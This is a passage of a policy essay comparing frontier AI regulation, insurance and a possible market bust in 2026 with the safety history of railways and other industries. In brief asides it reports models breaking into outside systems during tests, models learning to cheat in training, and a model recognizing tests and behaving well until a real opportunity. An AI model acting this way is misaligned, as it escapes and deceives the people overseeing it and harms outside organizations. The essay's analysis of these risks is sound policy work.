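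More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later backed a call by Amodei to slow down so that safeguards could catch up.

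Signing a letter takes little effort, and a leading company might like a rule that holds its competitors back. But the request also fits the race models, since no company wants to slow down alone. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Altman told the public OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI did so for two weeks.

### Money, rivals, governments or better models?

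The growing ability of the models probably explains more of the 2026 incidents than any change in how careful companies were. In 2026, a test environment left open to the internet led to a model breaking into another company. Models in 2022 wouldn't have had the skill to do that, even if someone had made the same mistake. Incidents could therefore have become more common even if companies had been getting more careful.

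Competition between companies is the best-supported explanation for the weaker promises, since both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to what rivals might do. Competition between governments adds to the pressure. President Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down. American companies have often argued that they can't slow down because China won't. Thorbecke thinks the Chinese companies' recent precautions have weakened that argument.

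But capital can't be neatly separated from competition, because investors fund the competitors. OpenAI's operating costs in the second quarter were about $19 billion. If it had only had its revenue to spend, it would have had to cut those costs by almost two-thirds, and Anthropic and Google would have faced a much weaker rival. The boom may have done most of its harm by keeping several companies in close competition for the lead, even if no investor took an interest in safety tests.

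One way to look for a direct effect of investors is to compare companies that rely on them with companies that have large profits of their own:

| Company | Main source of money | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Model entered outside systems during 2026 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Profits | C | Yes |
| Meta | Profits | D | Yes |
| OpenAI | Investors | C+ | Yes |
| Anthropic | Investors | C+ | Yes |

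OpenAI and Anthropic don't look worse than the other two companies, though they should if pressure from investors were the main danger. When Nolan wrote in early September, they were the only leading labs to have announced pauses in training. But four companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. People worried about AI's dangers founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that may matter more than where their money comes from.

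The groups also overlap. Google and Meta have public shareholders who watch their AI products closely, and both now spend more cash than they bring in. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI, so some of the investors' money came from the profits of older companies. As with the self-driving companies, the comparison would not reveal any effect the boom had on all four companies.

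The timing of OpenAI's August pause is some evidence against a simple story in which pressure from investors erodes safety. OpenAI announced the pause while shareholders were complaining about its slow growth, its losses were rising and a listing was ahead. However, it had just had a very public accident, which would make almost any company cautious for a while. A better test would be whether a company delays an important model for months when nothing has yet gone wrong. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the closest case, and a public model of the same class followed after about two months.

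## What does the historical record imply for frontier AI, in boom and in bust?

Earlier industries became safer when outsiders could inspect equipment before the public used it, when companies had to report accidents, and when independent investigators explained them. It also helped if insurers paid for the damage, or if safety equipment saved its owner money. As of December 2026, California requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, and two more states will do so from January. For AI, the other four conditions exist only in part or not at all.

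### What the law requires

California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and six companies have accepted deadlines under a White House accord.

| Rule | Starts | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty |
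| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model before release; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
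| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls; then adopt minimum standards | None |

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut this to $1 million. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine, especially if it is about to sell shares.

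Victims can't sue under these laws the way injured American railroad workers did under the law of 1908. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and New York's gives private citizens no right to sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

The White House deadlines are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. Illinois requires an audit, but the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

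The companies also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly for steamboats after 1838. Illinois has better protections than the steamboat law did. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee such auditors. That would be closer to the inspection service that Congress created for steamboats in 1852.

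In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

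### Inspections, reports and inquiries

From 1842, British inspectors could postpone the opening of an unsafe railway. None of the three state laws gives an official similar power over the release of an AI model. Approval before release would come too late for some dangers. A railway couldn't hurt its passengers before it opened, but AI models broke into other organizations' systems while companies were still testing them. California's bill partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

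AI comes closest to meeting the condition that incidents be reported. But the law firm ZwillGen summarizes California's definition of a critical incident as one that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control of the model. American telephone carriers reported dozens of outages a year, enough for a researcher to detect a trend, but a handful of near-disasters wouldn't be enough. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how much companies use their models, which the duties in the table don't require them to report. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, much as the FCC made outage reports confidential.

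Independent inquiry is much weaker in AI than in rail or aviation. Railway and air-crash investigators eventually gained the power to summon witnesses, but the outside reviewers who studied OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 worked on terms that OpenAI set. Employees can partly make up for this if they can report dangers safely. California and Illinois protect staff who do so, but DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

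Some AI precautions probably pay for themselves. A model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat customers, so repairing faulty training tasks should improve the product. But monitoring a model inside the company uses a lot of computing power, and customers can't tell whether a company does it. Companies have even less reason to pay for basic safety research if rivals can use the results for free.

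### Will insurers do for AI what they did for wiring?

Fire insurers wrote wiring rules in the 1880s because they paid for the fires. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could play the same role in frontier AI. Insurance can make a company careless because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. It improves safety only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where companies would otherwise take too little care and where each policy is large enough to justify close supervision.

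Trout thinks frontier AI companies take too little care to prevent catastrophes because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all. Insurers have little money at stake, because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few would sell coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of perhaps 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. Probably none would cover much more than $500 million.

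Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of coverage against named catastrophes, and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like those that insured mills in the 1890s. If they refused, the government could make insurers cover them jointly. American Nuclear Insurers, which pools nuclear risks, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the inspections. At a premium of 10%, the $2 billion of coverage would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-2026.

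An AI insurer, unlike a fire insurer, would have few accidents to learn from. If six developers each had a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, their insurer would wait about 17 years on average for its first claim. It would therefore have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have anticipated, but that they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic.

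The insurer would also lose no more from human extinction than from a $2 billion accident. Trout thinks safety efforts would hardly change above some level of damage anyway. That may be true of the effort a company makes in general, but it gives the insurer no special reason to look for the very worst outcomes. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.)

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, according to S&P Global. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* found that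 insurers were still deciding what to do, and that customers might influence them when renewing policies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that cyber or property insurance may still cover some AI losses.

Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help build an AI insurance market so that companies will adopt AI faster. But faster adoption and safer AI may need different policies. A business using a chatbot mainly needs coverage for small, frequent mistakes, while Trout sees the greatest safety benefit in insuring the companies that build the models against rare disasters.

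Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that catastrophic losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also warned in the prospectus that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

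### If the boom ends

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Both falls are well short of the 40% that Greenwood and his co-authors count as a crash. Funding also falls in a bust, but there was little sign of that by early December.

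If funding fell, some companies could last much longer than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. Anthropic could therefore manage for some time without new investors, unless its sales fell far short of its plans. OpenAI, which has large losses, would probably need new money sooner.

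Computing contracts are hard to escape, so an AI company short of cash would cut other spending. Long-term safety research and internal monitoring are easy to cut without customers noticing, as track repairs were on struggling American railroads. Switching off a monitoring system would also immediately free up computers for other work. Protection against data theft should last longer, because business customers ask about it. Nonprofits that test AI systems could also lose funding if their donors' wealth is in AI shares.

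A bust might also free computing power for safety research. If customers bought less than expected, a company would have idle computers it was already paying for, and any safety researchers it still employed could use them.

The state laws are weak here because their heaviest duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in sales the year before. A failing company whose sales dropped below that level would escape the Illinois audit the following year, even if it still had dangerous models. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would also escape it. In the illustrative race, new companies with great prospects and few assets took the biggest risks.

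A bankrupt company may also have to sell what it owns. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company said a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

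Selling a failed company's frontier model could do more harm than selling its users' chats. The model is a set of files, and whoever buys them gets its abilities without the people who monitored it. Laws written for developers may not cover a buyer who only runs the model. The largest companies would probably keep operating under bankruptcy protection, as WorldCom did, or a richer company would buy them whole. Smaller companies are more likely to break up. A model is also easier to steal from a company that has just dismissed its security staff.

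### Would slower spending reduce the danger?

The slump of 1908 made American railroad work safer almost at once. An AI bust could also immediately ease some of the pressure on safety work, because companies would have fewer training tasks to check and fewer new models to test. Some rivals would drop out, and safety researchers would have more time before each advance in capability.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the effect of that extra time. Training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly a company does it. Each month that people use a model that might escape control adds further danger. Slower progress means more of those months, but it also gives safety knowledge longer to grow. With Gan's standard settings, a modest slowdown reduces the overall danger. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the slowdown increases the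 danger slightly.

A bust would therefore help most if safety research continued while work on capabilities slowed. But it's quite possible that safety research would slow while work on capabilities continued, because a struggling company needs better products to sell. A bust in American shares also wouldn't necessarily slow governments or Chinese companies.

### Paying for safety early

Gan's paper is mainly about where the computing power for safety research should come from and when to use it. Gan imagines one lab during the 18 months between a model that can automate coding and one that outperforms the best human experts. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the scenario, this split leads to a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

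If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, the speed of learning relative to a 5% share is

½ + ½√(s/0.05)

Raising the share of computing power dedicated to safety from 5% to 14.8% makes safety learning only 36% faster, because half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. At the 5% share, growing safety knowledge halves the danger at any given capability about every eight months.

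Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, while capability research keeps its half of the computing power. Devoting a constant 14.8% of computing power to safety then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety computing power early cuts it to 51% for the same loss of services. Under this early schedule, the lab begins with over a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the climb in capability. Early safety work protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less from it because the models are still weak and the lab has fewer computers.

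If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the approach cuts the cumulative hazard by about half.

Gan also finds that a regulator who sets a constant share for safety research before learning how well it works does only slightly worse than one who waits and then chooses the best constant share, unless safety research also makes models more capable. This result is separate from the fall to 51%, which depends on changing the share over time.

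These figures follow from assumed risks and don't estimate the real danger. The 75% is the same scenario figure that Gan used for racing labs. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40%. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, that danger ends once the lab reaches the final capability, and that a regulator can see and control how the lab uses its computers. If labs were competing, a company that took computing power from its customers might lose them.

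The argument for starting early is more convincing than the exact percentages. Safety research is easier to fund in a boom, and once finished it can't be cut in a bust. A promise to spend later is much less reliable. OpenAI did not keep its 2023 promise of computing power for a safety team, even during the boom. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, which would be a smaller share of its total computing power.

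### Where the comparison with railways breaks down

Railways became safer partly because survivors learned from each disaster. For example, Parliament acted on brakes and signaling soon after the Armagh disaster. If the first great AI disaster is a permanent loss of human control, nobody will be able to pass a law in response. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

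Smaller accidents can still give warning, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but only if they resemble the large one. A model that can recognize a test might behave well until it has a real opportunity to do otherwise. The possibility of an irreversible accident is therefore the strongest reason to require precautions in advance, but it also has the least evidence behind it, since no industry in the historical record has had one.

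Far fewer companies build frontier models than were involved in coupler reform or airline inspection, and just six agreed to the White House deadlines. Six companies can meet in one room and adopt a rule on the same day, so none has to adopt it before its competitors. But one shared mistake could affect most of the industry, and researchers can't learn much by comparing so few companies. Most of the people who understand the technology also work for those companies, which can probably outbid the government for them, as a British railway did for Captain Coddington.

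Software is also easier to change than railway track. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user in an afternoon, while British railways took four decades to fit better signals and brakes. This weakens the case for strict rules at the start, because mistakes in a hosted product are quick to correct. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Quick changes can also make inspections out of date. A bridge changes little between yearly audits, but an AI company may replace its main model several times.

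### The case for waiting

Brunel warned that rules for iron bridges would turn his generation's errors into law. Lawmakers have similar reasons to be careful with AI. New York's original RAISE Act identified large developers partly by how much computing power they used, and the amended version uses revenue instead. Lawmakers made the change to match California, but a computing threshold could also have gone out of date quickly as hardware and training methods improved.

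Trout mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough to regulate a new technology well, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. American railroads had the second problem with their couplers.

Brunel's objection mostly doesn't apply to the three state laws, which require companies to publish their own rules and report serious incidents but don't specify how to build a model. It would apply more strongly to a federal regulator that had to approve each release, because officials might insist on tests that no longer measured the danger.

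Critics, including the Trump administration, also object to having a different law in every state. The conflicting state laws on railroad couplers partly support this objection. But two deadlines for reporting the same incident are much easier to handle than two couplers that don't fit together, because a company can meet the earlier deadline.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations, which change more slowly, will determine how fast its effects are felt. They therefore urge institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Telephone companies build resilience when they lay a second cable along a different route, so that service can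 continue if one is cut.

Resilience has an advantage in both booms and busts because it doesn't depend on an AI company keeping its promises or staying in business. Public funding can also continue when private funding stops. The American government kept building radio navigation stations through the Depression, and airlines became safer.

Whether resilience is enough depends partly on how much harm a model can do before society has adopted it. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, which didn't require any institution to change first. Better defenses at the targets might have stopped them. But people could not recover from a permanent loss of control, however well they had prepared, so anyone who thinks that outcome is reasonably likely will also want limits on the companies that build the models.
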